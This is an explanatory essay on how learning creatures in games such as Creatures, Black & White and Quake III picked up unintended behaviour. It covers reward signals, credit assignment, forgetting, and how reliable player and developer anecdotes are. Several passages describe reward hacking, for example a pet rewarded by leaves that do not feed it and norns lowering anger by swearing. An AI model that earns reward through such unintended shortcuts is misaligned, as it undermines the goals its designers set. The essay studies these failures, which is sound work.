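# Unintended learned behavior in game creatures and artificial life, and its lessons for training AI

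## Creatures that learn, and how we know what they learned

Some computer games and simulations contain learning agents, which are characters whose behavior depends on experience as well as on their author's rules. They include virtual pets, racing drivers, fighters, and organisms that breed inside a computer's memory. Researchers have built them since the early 1990s, and game studios began selling them a few years later. Many of these agents learned things nobody wanted them to. Those cases matter outside games because companies build today's AI models with the same basic methods. They reward a program for some behavior, or have it copy people, and then find out what it learned.

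Commercial games were an early test, in small worlds, of whether creatures that learn would pick up unintended behavior. It is hard to tell what these creatures learned, partly because most of what the public knows about them comes from stories, and many of those stories turn out to be about something other than learning.

### A pet that learns what to eat

Suppose a virtual pet has one drive, hunger, which the program stores as a number from 0 to 100. A drive is an internal need that a creature acts to reduce. The pet can eat a berry, eat a stone or kick a ball. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action, is a table with a number for each action in each situation (hungry or full). All the numbers start at zero. The pet usually takes the action with the highest number for its current situation, but occasionally it picks one at random.

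The program can also give the pet a reward, a number that makes the behavior before it more likely. Here the reward equals the drop in hunger. When the hungry pet eats a berry, its hunger falls by 30, and the program moves the entry for "hungry, eat berry" a tenth of the way from its old value towards 30. The entry rises from 0 to 3 after one berry, to 5.7 after two, and to about 26 after twenty. A full pet gains nothing from a berry. If overeating also brings a punishment of 5 (punishment makes the behavior before it less likely), the entry for eating when full moves towards minus 5. The pet learns to eat when hungry and not when full, although nobody wrote that rule. *Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996), the technical paper on the game of that name, describes the same outcome for norns, the game's main species of learning creature.

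Real berries take time to digest. Suppose hunger drops ten seconds after the meal, and the pet happens to kick a ball one second before the drop. Working out which action earned the reward is called credit assignment, and programs often do it crudely, by giving every recent action a share of the credit that fades with time. If the share halves every five seconds, eating the berry gets 25 percent of the full credit and kicking the ball gets 87 percent, so the pet learns mostly that kicking balls relieves hunger. More experience usually corrects the mistake, since kicking without eating doesn't reduce hunger, but the mistake may persist if the ball always lies next to the berry bush. The same problem arises with features of the situation. A pet that has only met red berries cannot tell whether its hunger dropped because it ate a berry or because it ate something red, and will presumably try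 a red mushroom.

The reward can also be wrong. If a leaf lowers the hunger number without feeding the pet, the pet will learn to rely on leaves and will starve while still earning high reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a learner earns high reward through behavior the designer did not want.

The learning described so far is lifetime learning, meaning change within one creature's life. Evolution can also produce pets that eat berries. If a hundred pets start with fixed tables of random numbers, the ones that eat stones starve and the others breed, and their offspring inherit the tables with small copying errors. After enough generations the population eats berries, though no single pet has learned anything. Fitness, the measure that determines which organisms reproduce, takes the place of reward. In this example fitness is survival, so nobody had to specify it.

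In imitation learning, the designer records what a person or another pet does in each situation and fits a policy to the records, so the new pet doesn't need hunger or death to learn. If the demonstrator snacks when full, the new pet will too. It also has no examples to follow in situations the recordings didn't cover. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it meets in use.

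Designers can mix these methods. Norns, for example, learn during their lives and also inherit the genes that lay out their brains. Designers can also stop the learning before the game ships, which leaves a frozen policy, one that doesn't change during play.

### A short chronology

- Early 1990s: the ecologist Thomas Ray's Tierra fills a computer's memory with small programs that copy themselves, with errors, and compete for space and processor time.
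- 1994: Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolves the bodies and the neural controllers of virtual creatures together, in a 3D world with realistic motion.
- 1996: *Creatures* brings norns, which learn and breed, to home computers.
- 1997: *Galapagos*, from the company Anark, puts a six-legged creature with an adaptive controller into a 3D maze.
- 2001: *Black & White* gives the player a giant animal to train. Its designer Peter Molyneux had begun work with a team of nine in February 1998, according to GamesRadar+'s *Playing God*.
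- 2005: Drivatar, in the racing game *Forza Motorsport*, builds computer drivers from the way players drive.
- 2022: Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy, which learned racing from reward, beats top human players of *Gran Turismo*.
- 2026: *Forza Horizon 6*, out on 19 May by Game Informer's *Forza Horizon 6* page, still calls its computer opponents Drivatars.

### Learned, or merely odd

The first creature the *Black & White* team got running kept swiping at its own leg. According to Molyneux, the team had told it to eat the nearest nutritious thing, which was its own body.

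The best-known story of a game creature going wrong is about a faulty rule, not about learning. The rule selected the nearest object with food value. The creature's own body had food value and was at distance zero, so the rule selected it. The rule lacked an exclusion for the creature itself. The creature needed no experience to behave this way, and more experience would not have corrected it.

Whether a behavior was programmed or learned determines how to fix it. A programmer can fix a bad rule by editing a line, but fixing a bad lesson requires changing the reward, the teacher or the training situations, and any creature that has already learned the lesson has to unlearn it. Three questions usually separate the two. Would a newborn copy with no history do the same thing in its first minute? Does the program store anything relevant to this behavior that experience could alter? Does the creature's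 actual history of rewards or examples lead to this behavior rather than another? A newborn copy of the leg-swiper would behave the same way, so the leg-swiper did not learn its behavior.

People mistake many other things for learning. Around the time of the E3 trade show in 2009, Molyneux told the games trade magazine MCV that players of his earlier game *Populous* swore its villagers showed fear, curiosity and ambition. A random number actually determined whether the villagers walked left or right. People also admired the visitors in his *Theme Park* for buying more drinks after they bought saltier chips, a behavior produced by one line of code.

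Days after the release of *Forza Horizon 6*, Pure Xbox's *Four 'Areas Of Improvement' Are Already Being Worked On* (2026) reported complaints that the game's Drivatars were too aggressive, and too hard to beat at the higher settings. The developer promised to investigate, and on 15 June Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026) listed improvements to "Drivatar difficulty balancing". The complaints don't show whether the drivers learned to be too fast or someone set a difficulty value too high. The name "Drivatar" doesn't show this either, because it has covered more than one method. The games site Wccftech described how earlier versions imitated the driving of people on a player's friends list, and how a later *Forza Motorsport* gave that up. The cause will remain unknown until someone documents the training.

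### Which sources to believe

Technical papers and source code deserve the most trust because they describe the mechanism, which limits what a creature could have learned. They are weaker evidence of what the creatures went on to do. Grand and colleagues wrote their paper before their game launched, called the project engineering rather than science, and said that sales figures would be their results. The paper is excellent evidence of how a norn's brain works, but it provides little evidence of what norns did in thousands of homes.

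The kind of source matters even when the speaker is the same. In the 1996 paper, Grand and two co-authors declined to claim that their creatures were alive. In a *New Scientist* interview in April 2000, quoted on Stanford University's *Creatures* page, Grand was "happy to call them alive" and thought of them as "creatures, not computer code". The norns' design doesn't explain the change, but an interview, unlike a paper, has no reviewers.

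Developers' recollections come next. They include details that no paper recorded, such as which bug appeared first, but they come years late, polished by retelling, and often from people with a new game to promote. When Molyneux spoke to MCV, *Black & White* was eight years old and the new product was Milo, a virtual boy. His most credible statements in that interview are that the villagers were random and that Milo "can't actually think", because designers gain little by making their own work sound simpler than its reputation. The leg story is somewhat credible for the same reason, and more so because it includes a specific mechanism that would produce exactly the behavior described.

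Player communities are less reliable sources on average, but the quality of their reports varies widely. A forum post that says "my creature hates me" is useless as a diagnosis. But if a player changes one value in the game's files, raises a fresh creature and posts the comparison, that is better evidence than most developers' memories because someone else can repeat the experiment.

Retold anecdotes with no identified witness are the weakest evidence. For example, the Dutch site Gamer.nl repeated a BBC News story about *Black & White*, which was then in development. In the story, a creature kept losing a stone-throwing game to another creature. For revenge it heated a rock, slipped it into the pile, and fell over laughing when its rival burned its hands, "all without being told what to do". The story gives no witness, no log and no history of the creature. Taken literally, it requires a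 creature that plans, predicts another creature's pain and enjoys it. The same scene could also have occurred if one creature put down a hot rock, another picked it up, and a laughing animation happened to play. Nobody can now check either explanation, so the anecdote cannot support any claim about learning.

### The Quake III bots that never learned peace

One legend is worth checking in full because it is famous and the documents needed to test it exist. *Quake III Arena* (1999) is a shooting game in which people fight each other or bots, which are computer-controlled players. In 2011, a post on the message board 4chan described a server that had been set up in 2007 with 16 bots fighting each other, then forgotten. According to the post, the bots were standing still four years later, and they turned to look at a visitor as he walked around. When he fired a shot, they all ran for weapons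 and killed him, and the server crashed. Each bot's file of learned tactics had supposedly reached 512 megabytes, for a total of 8 gigabytes. In the story, the bots had learned that the way to survive was not to fight.

The story took two years to reach the press. T3, a gadget magazine, got it from Reddit. On 2 July 2013, PCR published *Game's bots evolved to do absolutely nothing after four years* (2013), and the *Independent* published *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace* (Crookes, 2013), which stated flatly that the bots learn. HuffPost's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War* also said this, but an update later added at the top reported a tip that the original post was a joke.

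Anyone could have caught it without the tip, because the bots' programmer had published a full account of them twelve years earlier. *The Quake III Arena Bot* (van Waveren, 2001) says that the bot characters "do not change during gameplay". Van Waveren designed the characters to differ from one another, but each was meant to fight with the same style and skill every time. The thesis considers neural networks for choosing items and weapons, but rejects them in favor of hand-written preference tables in plain text. Van Waveren also wrote a manual for people who wanted to make new bots, under the pen name Mr Elusive. According to the manual (Mr Elusive, 2000), a character consists of four files, which contain its characteristics, chat lines, weapon preferences and item preferences, so there is no file of learned tactics that could grow to 512 megabytes.

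The closest the story comes to being true is a tuning method in the thesis. Ten or so bots with the same preference tables fight duels and are ranked. Selection favors high-ranked bots as the two parents and low-ranked bots as the one "child". The child's preferences are replaced with the average of the parents', changed slightly at random, and the process repeats with the game clock sped up. This is evolution, but it changes only which items a bot fetches and which weapon it draws, and no entry in those tables means "stop fighting". Peace also wouldn't last if the ranking counted wins and losses, because in a room full of bots standing still, the first mutant to shoot would win its duels and become a likely parent of the next child.

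Crookes asked Graeme Devine, a designer of the game, who said that bots might eventually just stand around, "probably due to a float error". Computers store many numbers with a fixed count of significant digits, so larger numbers can only change in larger steps. After four years, a clock that counts seconds in a common 32-bit format can advance only in jumps of eight seconds, and a bot that times its decisions by that clock might well stop acting. Devine's explanation is a sensible guess, but it isn't evidence that this happened, and Crookes closed by declining to "shoot down a good yarn". Devine also hadn't written these bots. In *Quake 3 Source Code Review*, the programmer Sanglard recounts that van Waveren took over the job after a first in-house attempt failed.

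Programs have learned to play *Quake III*, but researchers had to add the learning themselves, and neither of the two results described here involved programs making peace. In a thesis on the game's capture-the-flag mode, Gerrits trained teams of neural networks, partly by simulated evolution, and every method beat the game's own bots. Kelleher (2018), in *DeepMind’s AI Is Now Beating Humans at Quake*, reported that agents from the AI company DeepMind had reached human level in the same mode by learning from reward.

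### Why the funny cases crowd out the rest

HuffPost's original article admitted that the thread might be a hoax and added that "it does make for a good tale". Good tales spread whether or not they are true. People retell a failure when it is short, funny and seems to show a motive, such as revenge, pacifism or a desire to eat one's own leg. They are less likely to retell a gradual failure, such as a pet that slowly stopped doing much of anything.

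The effect can be strong. If, to use invented numbers, dull failures outnumbered funny ones twenty to one and people were fifty times as likely to pass on a funny one, funny failures would make up about 5 percent of what happened and 71 percent of what anyone heard about. Accurate anecdotes can therefore show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is or which kind a designer should worry about most. Researchers who evolve digital organisms have improved on the usual standard by publishing a collection of accounts from the people who ran the experiments. These accounts don't depend on retelling, but they were still selected for being surprising.

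Stories about these creatures also change in retelling. Tellers tend to keep the motive and drop the mechanism, because the motive is what makes the story funny. Observers may also have imagined the motive in the first place. Grand and colleagues saw norns apparently cooperate over a ball, and saw chases that looked like the result of "unrequited love". They wrote that they could hardly tell how much of this was genuine and how much came from "an observer's tendency to anthropomorphism", even though they had designed the norns' brain, chemistry and genes. Players, who see only what is on the screen, have far less information to judge by.

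## The reward signal inside the creature: why norns in Creatures 2 stopped learning

A norn's genes define its brain and body chemistry, so players could investigate misbehavior by changing a value in the gene file and hatching the result. Many had reason to do so after *Creatures 2* came out in September 1998, because its norns began forgetting how to eat after about an hour. Several people diagnosed the fault and several repaired it, but they disagreed about what was wrong. One diagnosis was a problem with the reward signal, which is easier to understand after seeing how the signal works in a healthy norn.

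### How a norn picks an action

Grand and colleagues built the first norn brain from about 1,000 simulated neurons with roughly 5,000 connections, and sorted the neurons into nine groups called lobes. Two lobes control attention. In one, each neuron stands for a class of object and fires when the norn senses one. The other adds up those signals over time, and its neurons compete until one wins. The norn then looks at the object that the winning neuron stands for and directs its next action at it.

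Learning mostly involves three other lobes. The perception lobe gathers about 128 inputs, including what the norn senses and how strong its drives are. The concept lobe has 640 cells, each connected to between one and four of these inputs, and a cell fires only when all of its inputs are active. *Concept lobe*, a page on the fan-run Creatures Wiki, gives the example "I am hungry AND I see food". The decision lobe has 16 cells, one for each possible action, such as "activate it" or "walk west", although *The AI of Creatures* (Zucconi, 2020) counts only 11 actions in the game itself. Each decision cell adds up the signals from links that favor its action and subtracts those from links that oppose it. The norn takes the action of the strongest cell. Its policy therefore lies in the links between concept cells and decision cells.

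A norn has only 640 concept cells, but its 128 inputs can form about 11 million patterns of one to four inputs. The designers therefore recycled cells. A cell starts with random connections, commits to a pattern when that pattern comes up, and keeps it as long as reward or punishment keeps reinforcing the connections. If the connections fade to zero, the cell is free for another pattern. The lobe should end up holding the few hundred patterns that matter to the norn.

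Old patterns also help in new situations. A norn that meets something big and green with staring eyes for the first time may already have cells for "big" and "staring eyes", and those cells let it use what it learned from earlier encounters with big things and staring things.

Each link has two weights. The short-term weight determines the link's current influence, and it jumps when reward or punishment arrives. The two weights then drift towards each other, the long-term weight more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both weights of a link opposing "approach it" start at 10, and a painful encounter raises the short-term weight to 50. If the short-term weight moves nine times as fast as the long-term one, they meet at 14. The norn strongly avoids the thing that hurt it for a while, but later is only slightly warier than before, unless the thing keeps hurting it. Grand and colleagues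 wanted this because a first experience may be worse than the average one.

Reward usually arrives a little late, which raises the credit assignment problem from the berry example. When a link's concept cell and decision cell fire together, the link becomes sensitive to reinforcement, and any reward that arrives before this sensitivity fades strengthens it. In *Mucking About with Norn Brains* (2016), a player describes using programs that display a norn's brain cells to watch this happen. A newly hatched norn, both bored and hungry, played with a toy, which relieved her boredom. Three links to "push" grew stronger. Two involved boredom, as they should, but the third ran from "hungry, and looking at a toy nearby", so the norn had begun to learn that pushing toys is good when hungry. The player stopped before finding out whether more experience would weaken that link.

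### The two reactions behind reward

In the 1996 design, a carrot does not release reward directly. Food, toys and other objects release chemicals that raise or lower drives, and reward and punishment form when those chemicals react:

- drive raiser → drive + punishment
- drive reducer + drive → reward

In the second reaction the drive itself is an ingredient. Without hunger, a hunger reducer has nothing to react with and no reward forms.

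Suppose a carrot releases 30 units of hunger reducer and 5 units of a chemical that raises sleepiness (again, the numbers are invented). A norn with 60 units of hunger gets 30 units of reward and 5 of punishment, so it becomes more likely to eat the next time it is hungry. A full norn gets no reward from the same carrot but the same 5 units of punishment, so it becomes less likely to eat when full. As long as eating is slightly punishing, a norn doesn't need the separate punishment for overeating that the pet in the earlier example needed.

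The genes in the finished game follow this scheme closely, with some exceptions. A player's gene-by-gene comparison of breeds from the first game, in *Begin at the Beginning, Again* (2011), shows that one unit of hunger reducer and one unit of hunger produce one unit of reward. But a pat from the user's hand adds 16 units of reward directly, on top of its effect on drives such as loneliness. A standard norn is also punished whenever its tiredness or sleepiness rises. The player pointed out that norns have little control over getting tired. A norn that gets tired while doing something useful is therefore punished for it, so the standard signal contained some noise even before *Creatures 2*. Two breeds from the Life Kit, an add-on for the first game, dropped this punishment.

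### What went wrong after an hour

Players called the failure One Hour Stupidity Syndrome. According to Creatures Wiki's *One Hour Stupidity Syndrome*, norns that had behaved normally began walking into walls, which players called "wallbonking", and forgot important things such as how to eat and sleep. *Creatures 2* norns lived about five hours by default, roughly half as long as norns in the first game, so an affected norn could spend most of its life in this state. The manual's instructions for getting norns to feed did not work reliably, according to Creatures Wiki's *Creatures 2*.

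Some decline with age may not have been specific to *Creatures 2*. In Creatures Community Chat's *Creatures 1* (2011), a player of the first game described norns that got dumber as they got older. The most difficult ones stood staring at a carrot, looking upset, and wouldn't eat even when told to. A slap or two got them going again. The player suspected a similar fault, but old norns in the first game were often stubborn eaters. Players who saw the same behavior in *Creatures 2* could easily have counted it as part of the syndrome.

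Lis Morris, a player who edited norn genes, traced the syndrome to the chemicals for reward and punishment. The norn's actions generated too much of them, and they built up in the brain. The norn was then constantly rewarded, whether or not it had done anything useful, and as Morris put it, "any decision was valid in any situation".

A leftover chemical does harm even if it adds the same amount to every action, so that eating is still more rewarding than walking into a wall. An example with invented numbers shows why. A hungry norn stands near food and can either eat or walk into a wall. Eating produces 30 units of reward, and hitting the wall produces 10 units of punishment. Each time the norn acts, the link to that action changes by a tenth of the net reward, which is the reward present minus the punishment present. (Real norns keep separate links for reward and punishment, but combining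 them simplifies the arithmetic.) Both links start at zero. The norn happens to eat twice and hit the wall three times.

| | Clean signal | 180 units of leftover reward |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the "eat" link at each meal | +3 | +21 |
| Change in the "wall" link at each bump | −1 | +17 |
| "Eat" link after two meals | 6 | 42 |
| "Wall" link after three bumps | −3 | 51 |

With a clean signal, the norn now prefers to eat. With the leftover reward, it prefers to hit the wall because it has done so more often. That preference makes it hit the wall again, which strengthens the preference further. If the norn did try both actions many times, it would instead lose its preference once both links reached their upper limit. If that limit is 100, the "eat" link reaches it after five meals and the "wall" link after six bumps.

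The leftover can get this high without any single large reward. If each action adds 20 units on average and half the chemical in the brain breaks down before the next action, the leftover settles at 20 units. If only a tenth breaks down, it settles at 180.

Wood Norns, a player-made breed from the first game, suggest that the size of a reward matters less than whether it clears. They get twice the normal reward for reducing almost any drive. The player who compared their genes kept two of them and described both as cheerful and good at eating and sleeping. Doubling the reward in the table's first column would raise the "eat" link to 12 and leave the "wall" link at −3, which would make the right lesson clearer. But two norns are a tiny sample, and Wood Norns also have extra instincts that reward them for eating, so the doubled reward may not explain their behavior.

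Morris's diagnosis also has to explain the hour's delay. In the example, the leftover gets close to its final level within about thirty actions, which should take far less than an hour. The damage to the links could be slower. Norns hatch with instincts, such as one that rewards eating when hungry, so a young norn starts out with good links. Too much reward would then build up bad links alongside them, and the long-term weights would follow slowly. Losing sleep would make this worse, because norns rehearse their instincts while they dream. A norn that forgot to sleep would stop refreshing the links that led it to eat. All this fits a norn that is competent when young and hopeless later, but it is a reconstruction, and nobody in the accounts of the syndrome measured it.

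### Two other diagnoses, and a norn that could not learn

Chris Double, who wrote tools for studying norn brains, focused on attention. The original norn could not choose what to look at based on what it needed. A hungry norn could not ignore a bouncing ball or the player's voice and look for cheese. Because a norn acts only on the object it is looking at, one that keeps looking at the ball cannot eat the cheese, however well it has learned that cheese is good. This flaw is serious, but norns have it from birth, so on its own it doesn't explain why they got worse after an hour.

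A player known as LummoxJR thought the concept lobe was too small for the perception lobe. This fits the delay better, because a young norn has plenty of free cells and trouble should start only when they run out. After that, the norn can learn a new pattern only by losing an old one, which might be the pattern for eating.

LummoxJR and Morris may have been describing different parts of the same problem. In the 1996 design, a concept cell keeps its pattern as long as reinforcement keeps arriving, then becomes free. In a brain full of leftover reward, nearly every pattern gets reinforced, so few cells would become free and the concept lobe could fill up. A larger lobe would take longer to fill. The Creatures Wiki treats the two diagnoses as separate, and it reports all three diagnoses second-hand and without measurements.

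One clue came from Socrates, a norn that somebody had altered so that it could not learn and had to rely on instincts and the player's guidance. Malkin (2025), in *Peeking inside the mind of a norn*, credits Socrates with the discovery that learning itself was faulty in *Creatures 2*, and says this led to the first of the major replacement genomes.

A norn that cannot learn keeps the links its instincts gave it. If it goes on eating and sleeping while otherwise identical norns forget how, learning must be making them forget. Malkin doesn't describe a side-by-side comparison, so it is hard to judge how clear the difference was. Socrates also could not settle the argument between Morris and LummoxJR, because without learning, leftover reward has no effect on the links and a shortage of concept cells for new lessons doesn't matter. Socrates is stronger evidence against poor attention as the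 whole explanation, since poor attention would hold back a norn whether or not it could learn.

On 21 March 1999, Double (1999) announced a program that shows what a norn's brain is currently rewarding or punishing. It reads the six chemicals in the concept and decision lobes that trigger learning, rather than the level of reward in the norn's body. The difference matters for Morris's diagnosis, which is about what builds up in the brain. Readings from one norn at ten minutes old and again at two hours, after it had stopped eating, would be better evidence than anything in the surviving summaries.

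### The repairs

Cyberlife, the company behind the game, had hired a player, Sandra Linkletter, known as slink, to create the genome. A geneticist the company brought in finished it. After complaints about the released version, slink published a corrected genome on 16 September 1998. Cyberlife had planned its own official update for the next day but released it on 22 September, according to the Creatures Wiki. Cyberlife and slink then argued about how much of slink's work the official update contained.

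Cyberlife credited Morris with two parts of the update, one dealing with how norns build and lose muscle and the other with how they make energy without oxygen. Neither obviously concerns the reward signal that Morris blamed for the syndrome. Many players remained dissatisfied, especially those whose norns still slept too little or showed the syndrome. Some also accused Cyberlife of gouging because it put an improved genome into a Life Kit for the new game several weeks before offering the genome as a patch.

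Many breeders switched to player-made genomes. Morris and Double worked together on the Canny Norns, combining their two approaches. According to Creatures Wiki's *Canny Norn*, this genome makes 79 alterations and adds three lobes, called Echo, Search and Choice. With these, a norn can identify a need, learn which object satisfies it and look for that object. It can also work out how an action affects a particular object. A later version, the Akamai Canny Norn, has a larger concept lobe and lives ten hours instead of five.

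LummoxJR's genome, Nova Subterra, has a modified brain designed by Double and adds four lobes and two chemicals. According to its website, as quoted in Creatures Wiki's *Nova Subterra*, the syndrome is cured and norns rarely walk into walls. The genome also makes norns less tired and better at sleeping, and mating and pregnancy less punishing.

The wiki's article on the syndrome describes all the replacement genomes as successes, including a third, Washu, which borrowed from the Canny Norns. Even if they all worked, their success wouldn't show which diagnosis was right, because each repair changed many things at once. When a norn with 79 alterations eats properly, nobody can tell which of them mattered. The repairs also weren't independent, since Double worked on both of the main ones, and the Akamai version enlarged the concept lobe, which was LummoxJR's idea. A repair could even work without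 fixing the cause. A lobe that steers hungry norns to food would help them eat even if reward was still building up elsewhere in the brain. Finding the cause would require undoing the changes one at a time, raising a group of norns for each, and seeing which groups declined.

The Canny repair may also have been less complete than its reputation suggests. *Vitra Canny Alpha Release* describes a genome that a modder built on the Akamai version in 2024. The modder warns that some of these norns "will still be stupid adults", and reports finding the cause of random stupidity in Canny-type brains but not a fix. A related fault was that some connections in the Search lobe formed before the norn hatched and could not be weakened by punishment, so a norn that hatched with an unhelpful connection kept it for life. The modder made the cells susceptible to punishment, which reduced the problem but did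 not eliminate it.

The same release describes two wrong lessons that norns learned from a working signal. In other genomes, bumping into a wall hurts, which could discourage norns from walking into walls. But the game also registers bumps while a norn is riding in a lift, so every ride was very painful, and norns need lifts to reach food. The modder made bumps painless and used them instead to prompt norns to try going up or down. Norns also sometimes looked at a cloud while one of their drives changed for an unrelated reason, connected the two, and became obsessed with clouds for life. The new genome periodically clears the attention cell for weather.

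With the lifts, the designer punished an event that usually accompanies bad behavior but sometimes good behavior. The cloud-watchers made the same mistake as the bored and hungry norn with the toy. Norns with either fault might look from the outside much like norns with the syndrome, since they too would fail to reach food, but neither fault involves too much reward.

### When new lessons erase old ones

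*Creatures 3* had a different memory problem. In its norns' 15-lobe brain, the old concept lobe became a 440-cell "combination lobe". According to Malkin, with the genome that came with the game, new learning constantly overwrote what this lobe had already learned, which sometimes confused the norns. Malkin gives the example of a machine that dispenses both fatty treats and pain.

Suppose a norn eats ten good meals, each worth 30, and then one worth −40 from the machine. If the newest lesson replaces the old ones, the norn values food at −40 and may refuse its next meal. If it instead averages all eleven meals, it values food at about 24 and keeps eating. The numbers are invented, and the example exaggerates the effect because a real link wouldn't lose everything in one step.

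Averaging makes a norn slow to adapt when the world really changes. If food turned poisonous after those ten good meals, so that every meal was now worth −40, the averaging norn would eat eight bad meals before its average fell below zero, while the overwriting norn would need only one. The two weights in the 1996 design were a compromise between these extremes, since the norn reacted strongly at first but changed its long-term opinion slowly.

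Players made a set of fixes for *Creatures 3* called Creatures Full of Edits. One of them sets the combination lobe to add new learning to old. Creatures Wiki's *Creatures Full of Edits* credits this with better memory and learning. Other fixes addressed some of the original signal's many small faults. One weakened an instinct to push buttons and lifts when bored, because norns had become obsessed with them. Another corrected a typo that turned pain into hunger for protein. A third fixed a loop called "swearing lets off steam". The wiki doesn't explain the loop, but the name suggests that norns could lower their anger by swearing. If so, they could earn reward without dealing with whatever made them angry, which would be reward hacking.

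hello-robotto (2016), in *An introduction to C3/DS genomes*, calls the edited genome a great improvement in learning and behavior and notes that the vast majority of newer breeds build on it. In Creatures Community Chat's *Creatures 3* (2011), a player tested it by hatching small groups of creatures, mostly six at a time, in an area without food and counting how many survived by finding their way through doors and lifts to a room with food. Among the breeds that the player tested in both forms, 53 of 65 creatures with the edited genome survived, compared with 54 of 65 with the standard one.

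The result is good evidence against a large advantage in finding food early in life, at least in that area. It is much weaker evidence about memory, because the creatures started as hatchlings with few old lessons for new ones to overwrite, and most of the survivors reached the food quickly. A fair test of the memory edit would be to raise both kinds of norn on good food for several hours, give each norn a few bad meals, and count how many kept eating.

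## Teaching by reward and punishment: wrong lessons in Black & White and Galapagos

A norn gets most of its reward from its own chemistry. The creature in *Black & White* (2001) also gets reward from the player, who strokes it after good behavior and slaps it after bad. This feedback avoids the norns' problem of chemicals lingering in the bloodstream, but the program has to infer which behavior the player meant to reward or punish.

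In Black & White, the player is a god who rules villages and raises a giant animal, which starts as a cow, a tiger or an ape. The animal can pick up trees, rocks and people, so what it learns affects the villagers.

### What the creature could learn

Richard Evans, the lead AI programmer of *Black & White*, gave the game's creature a fixed set of desires, such as hunger and anger. Experience could change the strength of each desire and how the creature acted on it, but couldn't add new desires. *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (Wexler, 2002), a university course paper, describes the design based on Evans's published notes.

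A perceptron, a neural network with a single layer, calculates the strength of each desire by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. In an example with invented numbers, a creature's lack of energy is 0.5, with a weight of 0.9, and the food in sight counts as 0.8, with a weight of 0.3, so its hunger is 0.69. The villagers' need for food is 0.7, with a weight of 0.6, so the creature's desire to help them is 0.42. Its hunger is stronger, so it eats. The player then praises it several times for feeding villagers, which raises the weight on their need to 1.0. The desire to help is now 0.70, so the creature feeds the villagers first.

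The creature starts life knowing that eating relieves hunger but not what to eat, so it may bite a fence, get nothing out of it and leave fences alone afterwards. It stores such beliefs about types of things in decision trees, which are series of questions where each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. According to Game Developer, the creature uses its tree to predict how the player will react. It stores facts about particular objects in plain lists of numbers, such as how much a fence, a shallow river or a rock obstructs walking.

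Wexler explains that the creature learned from orders as well as from strokes and slaps. If the player kept sending it to attack a certain kind of villager, it learned that attacking them was a good idea and might later do so unasked. It also copied things it saw villagers, other creatures and the player do. The creature was therefore often learning when the player did not mean to teach it. For example, a player who ordered a few attacks to save a village was also teaching it to attack.

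Players could use a leash to teach the creature deliberately. One kind made it watch the player closely and try to work out what the player wanted to achieve, since copying the movement alone would be useless. If the player drops a tree into a village store, the creature should learn to bring wood to villages that need it, but the same act fits "throw things at the village" just as well. The creature also could not see anything behind it, so it could easily miss the part of a demonstration that explained the rest.

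All this had to work with very little feedback. In GameSpot's *Black & White Updated Q&A*, the designer Peter Molyneux put the peak learning period between the ages of three and eight, with a creature's year lasting about an hour of play, so the period lasts about five hours. A player who strokes or slaps the creature every two minutes gives 150 pieces of feedback in that time, or five for each behavior if there are 30 to teach. A method that needs thousands of examples would not work. A single slap also had to make a visible difference, because a player who slapped the creature for eating a villager and then saw it eat another would conclude that slapping does nothing.

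Players also had to be willing to hit the creature. Molyneux said the game originally had a man and a woman in its place, and that the team switched to animals because it felt strange to stroke or hit humans.

### Nine attacks and one late slap

Evans's notes include an example, which Wexler reproduces, of a creature that has attacked nine towns and received feedback on each attack.

| Town | Defense | Tribe | Feedback |
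|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
| Friendly | Strong | Norse | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Strong | Norse | −0.2 |
| Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |
| Enemy | Strong | Greek | −0.4 |
| Enemy | Medium | Aztec | 0.0 |
| Friendly | Weak | Aztec | −1.0 |

To find which of the three features the player cares about, Evans used a method based on ID3, an algorithm by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan. It looks for the question that best sorts the attacks into groups with similar feedback, then repeats the search inside each group. Evans measured the disorder within the groups as entropy. Adding up the squared distance of each score from its group's average is simpler and leads to the same series of questions here.

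| First question | Disorder left |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Friendly or enemy? | 0.40 |
| How strong is the defense? | 2.48 |
| Which tribe? | 2.52 |

Whether the town is friendly is by far the best first question, because it puts four scores of −1.0 in one group and five scores that average zero in the other. Among the enemy towns, the best next question is about defense. The weakly defended town scored +0.4, the medium ones averaged +0.1 and the strong ones −0.3. So the creature leaves friendly towns alone, attacks weak enemies and avoids strong ones, which is presumably what the player intended.

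The tree separates the two remaining medium towns by tribe, because the Greek town scored +0.2 and the Aztec town 0.0. This rule is based on one attack on each town, and a slightly longer stroke could account for the whole difference. Because the method can learn from a single slap, it will also learn from a single accident in the player's feedback.

Suppose the creature attacks another weakly defended enemy town. The player approves, but before the player can reward it, the creature puts a passing villager in its mouth, and the player slaps it. If the program ties the slap to the attack, the last action the creature finished, the attack gets a score of −1.0. The average score for attacking weak enemy towns drops from +0.4 to −0.3. The creature now avoids the towns it should attack and has learned nothing about eating villagers.

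The program could spread the slap's penalty over recent actions, like the fading credit in the berry example. But even if only half the penalty went to the attack, the average would be −0.05. Correct slaps would also lose half their force, which isn't worth it for a creature that gets so few of them.

Besides this mistake about time, the same slap can cause a mistake about features. If the second town was Celtic like the first, the creature has seen two identical towns with opposite feedback, and no attribute can separate them. If the second town was Norse, tribe can separate them. Sorting the six enemy towns by tribe now leaves disorder of 0.50, while sorting them by defense leaves 1.02. The tree would therefore split on tribe first, and the creature would learn that Norse towns make bad targets, although the player never cared about tribe.

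Two more strokes worth +0.4 would bring the average for weak enemy towns back above zero, but the creature can earn them only by attacking such towns, which it has just learned not to do. The wrong lesson therefore stays unless the player notices and orders an attack. A mistaken reward is easier to correct, because the creature keeps repeating the rewarded action, giving the player more chances to slap it.

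### What players saw

In April 2001 a commenter in Slashdot's *Talking 'Bout Game AIs* described a creature that stood around growling, close to its maximum hunger. The player fed it and praised it, and the game announced, "from now on, your creature will eat more when it's tired." If the creature was both tired and hungry, one meal was not enough to determine whether the praise was for eating when tired or eating when hungry. The norn that learned to push toys when hungry made the same kind of mistake. The commenter considered such mistakes a huge problem for every learning algorithm, but complained more about the game's failure to let players know what they were rewarding.

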